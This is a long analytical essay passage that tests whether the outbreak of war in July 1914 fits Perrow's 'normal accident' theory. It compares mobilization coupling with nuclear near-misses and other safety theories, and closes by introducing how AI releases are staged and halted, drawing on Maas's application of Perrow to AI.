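*Physical dependence* links the parts of the systems in Perrow's industrial cases. When the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the water drained out without anyone having to notice or decide anything. Each country's mobilization had many such links. A late train delayed the next one, and a corps could not fight without its guns. There were very few between countries, since German trains did not depend on Russian ones to leave on time. The main exception was Belgium, because the German right wing needed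 its tunnels, bridges and junctions in working order.

Russia and Germany were linked by *reaction* to a rival's behaviour. Somebody had to notice the behaviour, somebody else had to interpret it and a government had to decide what to do, and any of these steps could go wrong or be delayed. Reactions are more error-prone than physical links between the parts of a machine because people can respond to things that have not happened, such as the supposed mobilization in Kiev and Odessa or the week of hidden German preparations that Joffre inferred.

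The mobilizations were less tightly coupled than their timing suggests. On 31 July, Germany declared its warning state 75 minutes after it had reliable confirmation of the Russian mobilization, but in the days before, Bethmann had held back generals who wanted to move. According to the historian Fritz Fischer, whose argument Trachtenberg summarizes, Bethmann was waiting for Russia to go first so that Germany could blame it for the war. France likewise put off general mobilization until Germany had sent its ultimatums. Both governments accepted some military delay for a political advantage, so in late July they still had some choice about when to mobilize.

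*Alliance commitment* explains how the quarrel spread to countries that had no part in it. Alliances are promises, which governments can interpret or break. Italy stayed out, and France had declined to back Russia in 1909 and 1912, according to Krivopalov's *The Signaling Function of Nuclear Deterrence and Some Non-Obvious Historical Parallels* (2026). An ally could also restrain a government by refusing to help it.

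Germany's war plan required it to respond to Russian preparations by attacking in the west, because German planners assumed that France would keep its promise to Russia. When the German foreign ministry suggested that France might stay neutral, Moltke answered that if Russia declared war and the French attitude was in doubt, Germany would have to declare war on France at once. The western attack also had to pass through Liège, in Belgium. Germany therefore went to war with France before France had to decide whether to honour its alliance with Russia, and Belgium, which belonged to neither alliance, was the first country to be attacked in force. Much of what looks like a Europe-wide mechanism came from these choices by the German general staff.

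### Armies that could afford to lose a part

Bracken's own account of conventional armies weakens his comparison between 1914 and nuclear forces. The armies of 1914 were conventional, and for such armies, he writes, "the key to survival was loose coupling", since a commander could sacrifice part of the force to save the rest. Nuclear commanders cannot safely do this. A single submarine near the coast might destroy much of the enemy's bomber force or kill the national leadership, so commanders have to respond to every small threat and rely on immediate warning and prepared reactions.

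Bracken was arguably thinking of armies in the field. An army in the middle of mobilizing is scattered among depots and railway wagons, and its commander has no complete units to sacrifice. Even so, each country also had units that were ready and ground that it could give up. France had its covering corps and its fortresses. Schlieffen had been prepared to let the Russians into East Prussia for a while so that nearly the whole German army could go west. Moltke was less willing to take that risk and assigned more troops to the region. By 1 August 1914, Bethmann was telling one of his ambassadors that if Germany fell behind, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at Russia's mercy. German leaders could have given up land to gain time, but they were increasingly unwilling to, understandably, since people lived there.

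The remark most weakens the nuclear comparison on its most important point, the risk of waiting. Bracken estimates that if the 1980 alert had gone on a little longer, the president would have had fourteen minutes to leave the White House and decide how to retaliate. If the attack had been real, a president who waited could have lost the bombers, the government and the means of giving orders. A government that waited a day in July 1914 risked losing some territory and, in Germany's case, the chance to surprise Liège, but it would still have had its army.

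## Whether the outbreak of war was a normal accident

Bracken thought that everything functioned as intended in 1914. Normal accidents begin with things going wrong, so the outbreak of war is an odd candidate for one. The classification matters because if the war was a normal accident, better ministers and generals could only have postponed it. The mobilizations may have been tightly coupled even if the war was not a normal accident.

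### Perrow's conditions in July 1914

In a normal accident, several things fail, the failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, and the people in charge cannot understand in time what is happening. Nobody intends the result either, which is obvious in the case of a reactor accident.

Many things went wrong in July 1914. The German attaché in St Petersburg reported a Russian mobilization that had not happened, Cambon's warning took a week to reach Paris, and the German ambassador in London passed on an offer that Britain had not made. *The Outbreak of World War I*, a university teaching page, also describes poor communication between soldiers and civilians, which was worst about the consequences of ordering general mobilization. Officials often did not realize how far the war plans would limit them. All of these count as failures in Perrow's sense. But the failures at Three Mile Island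 were serious only in combination, whereas in 1914 it is hard to find a single failure whose removal would have prevented the war. The false report of Russian mobilization, for example, came true two days later.

Some of the interaction was unanticipated. The Russians knew that Germany might respond to a mobilization, but not that it planned to attack Liège at once. Moltke knew this and kept it secret, whereas nobody at Three Mile Island knew that the relief valve was open. So the condition that the interaction be unanticipated holds for the ministers in St Petersburg, and perhaps for Bethmann, but not for the German General Staff.

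Perrow wrote in 1981 that operators in a normal accident usually assume that something more familiar is happening and act on that assumption. Joffre did something similar when he inferred a week of hidden German preparations. But unlike the staff at Three Mile Island, the cabinets of 1914 understood the main problem they faced, which was a crisis that could become a European war.

Whether the result was unintended depends on which result one means. Austria-Hungary intended a war with Serbia, and probably no government intended four years of fighting. Historians disagree about whether anyone intended the continental war that came between the two. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list six views of who caused it, some of which treat it as deliberate and others as inadvertent. Konrad Jarausch's view is the mildest of those that blame Germany. He argues that Germany took a "calculated risk"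 of a continental war to make gains, and that the gamble failed.

Perrow also used the phrase "calculated risk", for one of the categories that he contrasted with normal accidents. A "unique" accident is a freak event, such as a great earthquake that brings down a building. In a "discrete" accident, one thing fails, and the owners can say that they have fixed it. In a "calculated risk" accident, somebody knew of the danger and accepted it, as people reportedly did before the fire that killed the Apollo astronauts on the launch pad. If Jarausch is right, the war belongs in this last category. Perrow admitted that the category was messy, "open to debate after the fact and hidden from view before it", a description that also fits the century of argument about July 1914.

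In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow sets an even stricter condition for the quintessential system accident, that "no one did anything seriously wrong". Hardly any historian would say that of July 1914.

### Where the system ends

These answers treat Europe's armies and governments as one system. A railway officer in 1914 would have defined the system much more narrowly, which changes its position on Perrow's chart.

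| What the system includes | Interactions | Coupling | Place on Perrow's chart | What an accident would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One railway network | Mostly linear | Tight, with some slack | Tight and linear, with rail transport | A collision, or an army that assembles late |
| One army's war plan | Linear until the troops leave their trains, complex afterwards | Tight until the troops leave their trains, looser afterwards | Starts near rail transport and moves towards military adventures | An army in the wrong place |
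| All the armies and their governments | Complex | Loose for most of July, much tighter from 30 July | Complex, moving from loose towards tight | A war that the governments did not want |

The railways are easy to classify. *Coping with the Bounds* (1998), Tom Czerwinski's book for the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program, uses a railway company to illustrate a tightly coupled, linear system. The French collisions of August 1914 were component failure accidents on such a system and had nothing to do with starting the war.

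The most useful guide for an army's plan is *Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts* (Shoults, 2013), in which an American colonel used the chart to decide how closely commanders should control different operations. He put mobilization and deployment in the tight and linear cell and recommended detailed central control for them, because leaving the movements to subordinates would cause bottlenecks. Shoults was writing about modern American forces, but Germany's railway section also relied on detailed central control.

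Shoults also argued that an operation can change cells as it proceeds. When Israeli forces attacked the Egyptian fortress of Abu-Ageila in 1967, Ariel Sharon controlled the assault closely and then, as arranged beforehand, let his subordinates act freely once the defence gave way. The German plan of 1914 was similar in that it was detailed only up to first contact with the enemy.

The movement of Austria-Hungary's Second Army to the Danube and back fairly closely resembled a normal accident within a single army, because two plans that nobody had designed to run together interfered with each other. But Conrad had combined them against Straub's advice. Perrow excluded disasters caused by large, avoidable mistakes, so he would probably have excluded this one.

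The theory may apply to all the armies together. Perrow thought that it best suited single, hard-wired systems, but *Accidents, Normal* also allows that an organizational "field", a set of organizations that deal with one another, can have a system accident. His example is Lee Clarke's study of an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, that was contaminated with dioxins. The contamination was a simple component failure accident. The organizations involved then fought over its cause, who was responsible and who should control the clean-up, and their entanglement led to a cascade of further failures. This is a better model for the July Crisis than a reactor is, although the armies, presumably unlike the agencies in Binghamton, were planning to attack one another.

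Shoults's example of a military operation in the tight and complex cell is Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that ended with a simulated nuclear release. Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack and put nuclear forces on alert. (Shoults thinks this was possibly the closest the world has come to nuclear war, but historians disagree about how dangerous it was.) As in 1914, one side's preparations looked threatening to a rival that could not tell what they were for.

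The difficulty in calling the war a normal accident is where to draw the system's boundary. A single railway network or army was tightly coupled, but a European war was not an accident that could happen within it. A system large enough to include the war also includes the looser links between cabinets. Using the railways' tight coupling to explain a war in the wider system confuses two different systems.

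### Vague categories

Some engineers think such trouble starts with Perrow's definitions. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), call the definitions vague and his chart arbitrary. They object that he classified whole industries, when engineers can design two plants for the same purpose with quite different amounts of coupling. His chart classes space missions as tightly coupled, but they say spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some positions on the chart from how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular.

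The military writers provide more evidence of this vagueness. Perrow classed assembly lines as loosely coupled, while Shoults cites one as an example of tight coupling and says people could argue about his own placements indefinitely. Even the difference between a component failure and an interaction can depend on definition. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. If so, the channel between the German attaché and Berlin was a component, and his false report was a component failure.

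Perrow partly answered this in *Accidents, Normal* by citing research by Fred Wolf and Eli Berniker, who found a way to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants and whose results supported the theory. The engineers also objected that mining is dangerous despite its place on the chart, while airliners have a very good record. Perrow could have replied that he was predicting where system accidents would happen, and that he thought most accidents were of other kinds.

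The complaint about vagueness has more force for 1914, because the phrase "tight coupling" blurs three types of coupling. Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers distinguish several types, including time, information and control coupling. Trains on the same line were coupled in time, Russia and Germany were coupled by information, and each government was coupled to its general staff, at least in principle, by control.

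### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and her colleagues also criticize Perrow for assuming that accidents start with failures. They argue that an accident can happen when every component does exactly what its designers specified, so the outbreak of war might still count as one. The *Mars Polar Lander* crashed even though its legs, software and engines all worked. The legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early.

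People can likewise make decisions that are each sensible but disastrous together. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, those responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the schedule did not know how their decisions would interact. Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system, and reliability as a property of its parts. If they are right, the war could have been an accident even though the war plans worked.

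A defender of the label "normal accident" can make a good case. Each general staff's plan made some sense on its own, but nobody had examined the plans together. Russia started early because its railways were slow, and Germany hurried because Russia was starting earlier. The staffs also shared a mistaken belief in the advantages of attacking, which Van Evera argues created or magnified many of the dangers of the crisis. In Perrow's terms this was a common-mode failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Europe's general staffs likewise could not correct one another's judgement, because they all held the same mistaken belief.

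An accident can result from a deliberate act. *Accidents, Normal* describes Scott Snook's study of two American fighter pilots who shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials, in clear weather, after flying past to inspect them. The pilots meant to fire but not to kill people on their own side. Similarly, a minister could have meant to order a mobilization without meaning to start a European war.

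The comparison with a normal accident fails if the ministers chose war knowingly, because nobody at Three Mile Island ordered the core to melt. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, argues that small groups of men in each capital decided on war deliberately, as an instrument of policy. The declarations of war support his argument, since governments issued them separately from their mobilization orders. Austria-Hungary declared war on Russia six days after ordering general mobilization. Germany declared war on Russia the day it ordered mobilization, but its timetable did not require this, since most of the army was going west.

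Perrow also deliberately left some large harms out of his book. Piccard's *Book Review* notes that it omits the damage from burning fossil fuels because that damage happens "by design, not as an accident". A war that results from carrying out a war plan would seem to be excluded for the same reason.

The engineers' approach does not remove this difficulty, because they define safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, and someone must first decide which losses are unacceptable. Everyone involved with a spacecraft agrees that it should not crash, but in July 1914 not everyone agreed that war should be avoided, since Conrad's aim was a war with Serbia.

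Their approach is more helpful for identifying who was supposed to keep the whole system safe. In Germany, the Kaiser and the chancellor had that responsibility, though they may not have known all of the plan. No one had it across the states as a group. Britain proposed a conference that might have given Europe a weak form of control, but Berlin and Vienna ignored the proposal.

### Reliable staffs and safe ones

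Another school holds that good organization can keep hazardous systems safe. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar organizations with good safety records. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features these organizations are supposed to share, including redundancy, constant training, a strong safety culture, learning from near-misses, and authority for the people closest to a danger.

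The railway staffs of 1914 had some of these qualities. They revised their plans every year, left spare hours in the timetable, and delivered millions of men roughly on schedule. In this sense they were among the most reliable organizations of their time. But an organization can be reliable without being safe. Leveson and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals while poisoning the people around it.

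The high-reliability researchers could fairly reply that 1914 does not test their theory. The leaders of the organizations they studied made safety a top priority alongside performance, whereas no general staff had the job of keeping the peace. But if the theory doesn't cover such organizations, it explains little about 1914. Leveson and colleagues think it also explains little about most hazardous industries. They say that the researchers chose stable organizations with nearly complete technical knowledge, and observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when bad weather was a good enough reason not to fly.

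A halt to mobilization can nevertheless be compared to an aborted landing. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, which is safe because there is little traffic over the open sea and the pilot can go round again. At a busy airport, however, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A government that stopped its army alone in 1914 was like the pilot at the busy airport, because it reduced the danger of starting a war but increased the danger of losing one. It would have been much safer for all the governments to stop together, but nobody had the authority to order that.

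Perrow's advice on military command would not have solved this problem. In a chapter of Gansler and Binnendijk's *Information Assurance* (2004), he criticized the Pentagon's plans for "network centric warfare", which would link all its forces through shared information. He thought that the fog of war might give way to a "fog of systems", and that senior officers with too much information would interfere in matters they did not understand. In a 1999 exercise, a team with handheld screens showing the enemy's positions lost to a team with cheap walkie-talkies. Perrow preferred each level of command to pass up only a summary and leave the units below it largely alone, as power grid coordinators do.

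The German army already did much of this in battle, and did it well. But the General Staff also kept its plans for Liège from its superiors. Such discretion protects a field commander from meddling when the country is already at war. In July 1914 those superiors were still deciding whether to fight, and to decide they needed to know what the army would do in its first three days.

### Sagan's test

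The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The limits of safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This case should have favoured the optimists, because the arsenal was well funded and under strict military discipline, and its leaders badly wanted to avoid an accident. Sagan found that backup systems, discipline and learning from experience had not made the arsenal safe.

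Several of Sagan's examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he took for an intruder, and at an airfield in Wisconsin the alarm wrongly signalled that war had begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later a radar station detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone was running a test tape of a missile attack, and its staff reported that an attack was under way. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of his cases, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch when the alert began. The Air Force went ahead with the test while it was arming other missiles there with nuclear warheads.

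None of these incidents led to a war. Leveson and colleagues think that the evidence can be read as either a series of lucky escapes or proof of a robust system. Sagan's reading is more convincing, at least for the Wisconsin alarm, because a safeguard that depends on a man reaching the runway in time is weak.

Sagan's near-misses look much more like normal accidents than the outbreak of war in 1914 does. In 1962 ordinary routines combined by chance to make people believe, wrongly, that an attack had begun, and the danger passed once they learned the truth. In 1914 accurate information often made things worse. Germany declared its "danger of war" after receiving reliable news from Russia, and the Kaiser let his troops into Luxembourg once he learned that the report from London was mistaken.

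Perrow credits Sagan with showing how groups inside an organization put their own interests before safety, so that training suffers and the organization fails to learn lessons. This explains one feature of 1914 rather well, since the German General Staff's secrecy and the Russian generals' advice to Sazonov both fit the description.

Of these theories, Leveson and her colleagues' fits 1914 best when combined with Sagan's point about group interests. The armies were reliable, but their plans were dangerous in combination and nobody controlled the whole system. This explains how the system was unsafe, but it doesn't make the war an accident. Judging by the declarations, the war fits Perrow's category of "calculated risk" better. The speed with which German mobilization became an invasion of Belgium is the part that most resembles a normal accident. It surprised people in several capitals, possibly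 including Berlin, although Moltke had planned it.

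## How far coupling explains the war

Tight coupling can help cause even a deliberate war, because the way an army mobilizes can lead its government to fight sooner or against more enemies. Writers who blame the mobilizations for the war of 1914 may therefore be making any of several claims, some much better supported than others.

### Four claims

The table lists four claims, from the strongest to the weakest.

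| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling caused the war | Governments that wanted peace went to war because their mobilizations left them no other course | Governments had accepted war before they mobilized |
| Coupling removed the time to avert the war | Governments were close to terms that both sides could accept, and lacked only days | They had no such terms, or had wasted the time they had |
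| Coupling widened a local war | States came in because of where and when an army had to move | The same states would have come in anyway |
| Coupling shaped only the opening campaign | The plans explain dates and routes but not who fought | A date or a route brought in a state that would otherwise have waited or stayed out |

All four depend on what would have happened otherwise. In *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, Goertz and Levy (2005) call this reasoning a "necessary condition counterfactual": if X had been absent, Y would not have occurred. Whether X is necessary can differ from one stage of a crisis to the next. For example, coupling might have been necessary for Britain to enter the war on 4 August but unnecessary for Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia.

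A chapter by William Thompson in the same book applies Perrow's idea of a system accident to the many rivalries between European states, which interacted unpredictably around 1914. That may be a sound way to think about the war, but it places the complexity in politics, where railways explain much less.

### Leaders who chose war

David Lloyd George, a British cabinet minister in 1914, wrote in his memoirs that the nations "slithered over the brink". Henry Kissinger later blamed a political and military "doomsday machine", and the popular historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that military schedules dragged the heads of state forward. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg observes that such accounts appeal partly because they excuse the politicians.

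Herwig calls the timetable argument "specious". His best evidence is that generals had asked for war before and had not got it. Conrad did so year after year, and his government refused him each time. In July 1914 the generals again had to wait for the politicians to decide. In most cases, treaties did not force governments into the war either. Germany had promised to help Austria-Hungary only against an unprovoked attack, and Italy used similar terms as its reason for staying out.

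Politicians made the decisions, but they chose among options that soldiers described to them. Sazonov knew he was risking war, but he might have chosen differently if Russian officers had prepared a partial mobilization.

Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, a 1990–91 article, that leaders knew what mobilization implied. In the 2017 forum he adds that the Russians, like everyone else, understood the basic logic of the German plan. German civilian leaders understood it too. Van Evera quotes Bethmann as saying that once Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it had to strike at once to have any chance of winning. Whatever Bethmann knew about Liège, he did not think mobilization would leave time for diplomacy.

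If leaders knew the risk, the next question is what they wanted. In his own chapter in Goertz and Levy, Levy ranks four possible outcomes by each government's preference, including a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war that also involved Germany, Russia and France, and a world war that Britain joined as well.

| Government | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
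| Austria-Hungary, Germany | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Russia, Serbia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |
| France | Negotiated peace | Local war | World war | Continental war |
| Britain | Negotiated peace | Local war | Continental or world war (no settled order) | |

These rankings can explain a continental war without any reference to railways. Austria-Hungary prefers a local war to a settlement and has German support, so it attacks Serbia. Russia ranks a local war last, so it intervenes. Germany prefers a continental war to a settlement, so it backs Austria-Hungary, and France backs Russia because it fears losing the alliance. Every government preferred a negotiated peace to a world war, but German leaders expected Britain to stay out, at least until it was too late to save France. Levy thinks that Germany would not have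 supported an attack on Serbia without this mistaken belief.

Copeland goes further and argues that Germany ranked a continental war above a local one, because its leaders wanted to fight Russia before Russia became too strong. On either ranking, Germany preferred some kind of war to a settlement. Historians infer such rankings partly from the decisions they then use the rankings to explain, which is a real weakness, but there is also independent evidence for Germany. After the war Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary in 1914, recalled that Moltke had asked him that May to provoke a war soon, while Germany could still win. Bethmann admitted during the war that it had been preventive "in a certain sense". I would need strong evidence to believe that governments like these went to war mainly because they had mobilized.

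### The last days of July

A lack of time can explain the war only if governments were using the time they had to seek a settlement. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should build Austria-Hungary a "golden bridge", and that there must be a way to punish Serbia while sparing its sovereign rights. At about the same time, he cabled his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little attention any government paid to the terms of a settlement.

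The most promising proposal was for Austria-Hungary to occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and stop there while the powers mediated. The Kaiser suggested it on 28 July, after reading Serbia's conciliatory reply. According to Levy, Bethmann held the message back for about twelve hours and changed its content, and it reached Vienna only after the declaration of war on Serbia. Count Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, thought an occupation would leave the Serbian army intact and only postpone the problem. While Bethmann was urging restraint on Vienna, Moltke was urging Conrad to mobilize, and Conrad complained that he could not tell which of them ruled in Berlin.

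Bethmann's appeal to Vienna in the early hours of 30 July is the best evidence that more time might have helped. Copeland considers it a charade, meant to make Germany look innocent. Trachtenberg believes it was sincere and that news of Russia's partial mobilization prompted it. Levy agrees that it was sincere but attributes it to a warning from Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, that Britain could not stand aside if France became involved. Levy has the better evidence, because Bethmann had described the Russian measures as far from meaning war. He stopped trying to pin the blame on Russia, and hinted that Germany might abandon its ally, only after Grey's warning reached him.

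If Levy is right, an earlier British warning would have done more for peace than slower railways. Albertini thought that Grey could probably have prevented the war, at least for a time, by speaking plainly before the afternoon of 27 July. Grey waited because most of the cabinet opposed intervention and he worried that firm support would encourage Russia.

Military schedules even left some time that the diplomats wasted. Austria-Hungary could not begin its invasion until about 12 August, and Conrad wanted to delay declaring war until then. Berchtold insisted on declaring it on 28 July to satisfy Germany and the press at home. Russia also had a military reason to wait, because with each day of delay more of the Austro-Hungarian army would have left for Serbia, and Conrad could not easily have brought it back.

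The Tsar ordered general mobilization 32 days after the assassination. The coupling between mobilizations then eliminated the few days left for negotiation, just as Germany and Britain were becoming serious about a settlement. Those days could have produced one, but it might only have postponed the war. Richard Ned Lebow, another contributor to Goertz and Levy, argues that within three years Germany would have been too weak to fight on two fronts. Levy replies that German leaders knew this and would have looked for another pretext for war before then.

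### Belgium and the British cabinet

The claim that coupling widened the war has better support, especially for Britain. On 27 July five ministers warned they would resign if the cabinet decided to defend France against a German attack. As late as 1 August, Grey said the government could not propose sending an army to the continent. For years, arguments about the balance of power had failed to move the radicals in the cabinet. Levy thinks the invasion of Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839, persuaded them.

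The Germans invaded Belgium because of where their trains unloaded and how soon they needed Liège. Without that invasion, Britain would probably have entered the war later, if at all. Levy does not call the invasion strictly necessary for British entry, since Grey might have won over the cabinet anyway once France was close to defeat. But a route that staff officers had chosen for military reasons helped to give Germany the enemy its civilian leaders most wanted to avoid. Coupling therefore shaped more than the opening campaign.

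Coupling explains less about France. The Franco-Russian alliance committed both countries to mobilize if a member of the opposing alliance did, but the French president, Raymond Poincaré, also intended to support Russia. According to diary notes cited by Trachtenberg, Poincaré thought on 6 August that the worst thing that could happen would be for Germany to accept American mediation.

Coupling explains almost nothing about the states that joined later, because none of them was rushing to match a neighbour's mobilization. Herwig describes how the Japanese foreign minister took his country into the war after consulting a few advisers, because he saw a chance to gain territory. The Ottoman leaders negotiated with both sides, and Germany offered them gold, land and two warships.

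### Routines and the belief in attack

Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, treated military plans as organizational routines, which can narrow a government's options without anyone intending it. One example is Austria-Hungary's harvest leave, which kept many soldiers at home bringing in the crops until 21 or 22 July. Recalling them early might have disrupted the harvest and the railway plan, and would have given away the surprise. Conrad also told Berchtold on 6 July that an invasion could not begin until two weeks after mobilization.

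These army routines made Austria-Hungary slow, which may have been as dangerous as German haste. In early July, much of Europe sympathized with Vienna over the assassination, and a quick, limited strike might have stayed local. That sympathy had faded by the time Vienna sent its ultimatum. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, also contributed to the delay by opposing war until 14 July.

Van Evera traces the rigidity of the plans to the belief that attackers had the advantage in war. General Ferdinand Foch, a leading French theorist, tried to prove this with arithmetic. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and at ten shots a minute each they fire 10,000 more. Foch concluded that better guns favour the attack.

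But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch left out cover. Suppose, for illustration, that one shot in 100 hits a man in the open but only one in 1,000 hits a man in a trench. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers lose about 50 men in the five minutes it takes to cross the open ground, and the defenders lose about 10. At ten shots a minute, the attackers lose nearly 500 and the defenders about 90, so faster fire helps the side that can stay under cover.

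Van Evera's argument connects this belief to several of Perrow's marks of tight coupling. If a small head start can win a war, a staff will plan for speed and leave little slack. Officers will also prepare only plans they think are safe to use. Van Evera suspects that the Russian staff avoided planning a partial mobilization partly because ministers might then have ordered one. If an enemy can exploit any confusion, ministers will also be afraid to improvise when no suitable plan exists.

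Coupling was therefore largely a product of doctrine, but once it existed it could still act as a cause. Germany had dropped its eastern plan because Moltke believed in a quick victory in the west, and on 1 August the lack of an eastern plan constrained the Kaiser, whatever he believed about the value of attacking.

But doctrine was only part of the explanation. French generals believed in attack at least as fervently as German ones, yet Plan XVII let Joffre wait. Germany also faced two strong enemies, one of which mobilized slowly, and its planned route ran through a neutral country's fortress. Austria-Hungary's harvest leave had nothing to do with offensive doctrine.

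### Mobilizations that did not lead to war

If mobilization always led to war, politicians' intentions would hardly matter once the order went out. Two Russian soldiers came close to saying this in the 1920s. Boris Shaposhnikov, who later became a Soviet marshal, wrote in 1929 that "mobilization is war, and cannot be thought of otherwise". General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who headed the Russian army's mobilization section in 1914, held a similar view in exile.

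Both men knew the subject well, but neither was a neutral witness. Shaposhnikov was running the Red Army's staff and had to plan for the next mobilization, so his sentence works better as a warning to governments than as a historical law. Dobrorolsky had prepared the order that Germany blamed for the war. He also wrote that the war was already decided on 24 July and that the later telegrams were only staging for a historical drama. If so, ministers chose war before any reservist boarded a train, which supports Herwig's account more than an explanation based on timetables.

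Krivopalov argues that Shaposhnikov's rule applies only to the confrontation between the two alliances in the early twentieth century. He counts six full or partial mobilizations of the Prussian and later German army between 1850 and 1913, of which three led to no war, one to a local conflict and two to major wars. He lists the three peaceful ones as the mobilizations against Austria in 1850, France in 1859 and Austria again in 1870.

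The last of these must be a mistake, because Prussia's mobilization in 1870 was against France and was followed by a major war. Its war with Austria was in 1866. If the local conflict is the 1864 war with Denmark, five mobilizations can be identified, and two of them ended without war.

Two of the five mobilizations ended without war, so mobilization did not always lead to it. But these two cases are weak evidence about 1914, because the Prussian army of the 1850s had no plan to seize a foreign city in the first few days of mobilization. None of the listed mobilizations came after 1870, so Germany had never tried out such a plan.

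Austria-Hungary's measures of 1912 make a better comparison, because the alliances were the same and the railways were nearly the same. During the Balkan crisis that winter, Austria-Hungary called up 222,000 reservists, about a quarter of its total. Russia did not respond in kind, Serbia gave up its claim to an Adriatic port, and the reservists went home. Krivopalov himself describes the call-up as manageable and reversible, so even his narrower version of the rule is too broad. The Netherlands and Switzerland also mobilized in 1914 but stayed neutral throughout the war.

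Van Evera's narrower explanation fits these cases better. He argues that mobilization meant war in 1914 because it meant war for Germany. In 1912 Germany did not mobilize. The lesson Russian officials drew from that winter may have done more harm than any timetable. Krivopalov thinks they came away afraid of missing the next hidden mobilization and being humiliated again, which partly explains their haste in July 1914.

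### The same leaders with flexible plans

Suppose that Germany had kept a workable plan for fighting in the east and had no plan to attack Liège, and that Russia could mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. The leaders and their aims stay the same.

Had the mobilization plans been more flexible, Austria-Hungary would still have sent its ultimatum and attacked Serbia, because neither decision depended on the German or Russian railways. Russia would have mobilized its southern districts, and Germany would probably still have gone to war with Russia. Germany had warned on 29 July that it would respond even to a partial mobilization, and Van Evera therefore thinks that writers have exaggerated the role of Russia's inflexible plans. The Kaiser's wish on 1 August to fight Russia alone, which Bethmann eagerly supported, also suggests that Germany would have fought Russia anyway.

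If Germany had had a limited eastern plan, war in the west would have been much less certain. France would have mobilized under its alliance, but no German army would have been crossing its border. The French constitution required both chambers of parliament to approve a declaration of war, and in 1914 the government avoided a vote by saying that France had been attacked. Without a German attack, Poincaré would have had to ask for a vote over a Balkan quarrel for which he knew the French had little enthusiasm. Britain would not have had an invasion of Belgium to respond to. Van Evera concludes that with such a plan, the war might well have stayed in eastern Europe.

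One problem with this counterfactual is that leaders with the same beliefs about attack would probably have abandoned their flexible plans, as Moltke did, or left them unused for fear of a French attack from behind. Flexible plans might also have made war more tempting, since a government that expects to fight only one enemy has less to fear.

### The same plans with leaders who wanted peace

If every government had preferred a settlement to any war, Germany would not have encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, even with the same mobilization plans in place. Levy and Albertini both think that Vienna would not have gone ahead without German support, so the crisis would probably have ended in July with Serbian concessions, and the plans would have gone unused, as they had in earlier crises.

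The case is harder when the leaders want peace but a crisis has already begun. In his introduction to the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Jervis compares states on the brink of war to players of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Leaders who wanted peace would be playing a different game, in which each would prefer to wait if the other waited and would mobilize only for fear of being caught unprepared.

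Some invented numbers show how coupling affects that fear. Suppose a government values peace, with both sides waiting, at 10, mobilizing alone at 6, both sides mobilizing at 4, and being caught unprepared at 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side will wait, then waiting is worth 10*p* and mobilizing is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so waiting is better only if *p* is above one half. If the army could recover from a late start, so that being caught unprepared was worth 3, waiting would be better whenever *p* was above one fifth.

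With tight coupling, peaceful governments need more trust and have less time to establish it. A false report like the one about Kiev and Odessa would be far more dangerous to such governments than it was to those of 1914, several of which had already accepted the risk of war. Peaceful governments would also need to know their own plans, or a mobilization meant as a precaution could put their troops in Belgium within days.

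## How AI releases are staged, halted and reversed

A government that wanted to stop its mobilization in 1914 had to reach men who were already on trains. Most AI developers can stop a model more easily, because people use it by sending requests to computers the developers control. How quickly a developer can stop a faulty model depends on its *AI deployment pipeline*, the steps it uses to test, release, serve, update and withdraw a trained model.

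### Two early applications of Perrow to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI and argued that many AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled. They are complex because nobody can fully predict or inspect what a trained network does, and a failure may come from a sensor, the training data, an attack or somewhere else. They are tightly coupled when they act so fast that a human supervisor may notice an error too late to stop it, as in automated share trading. Maas also warned that safety devices add parts that can fail, that operators may not recognize a near miss, and that companies may keep quiet about incidents to protect their secrets.

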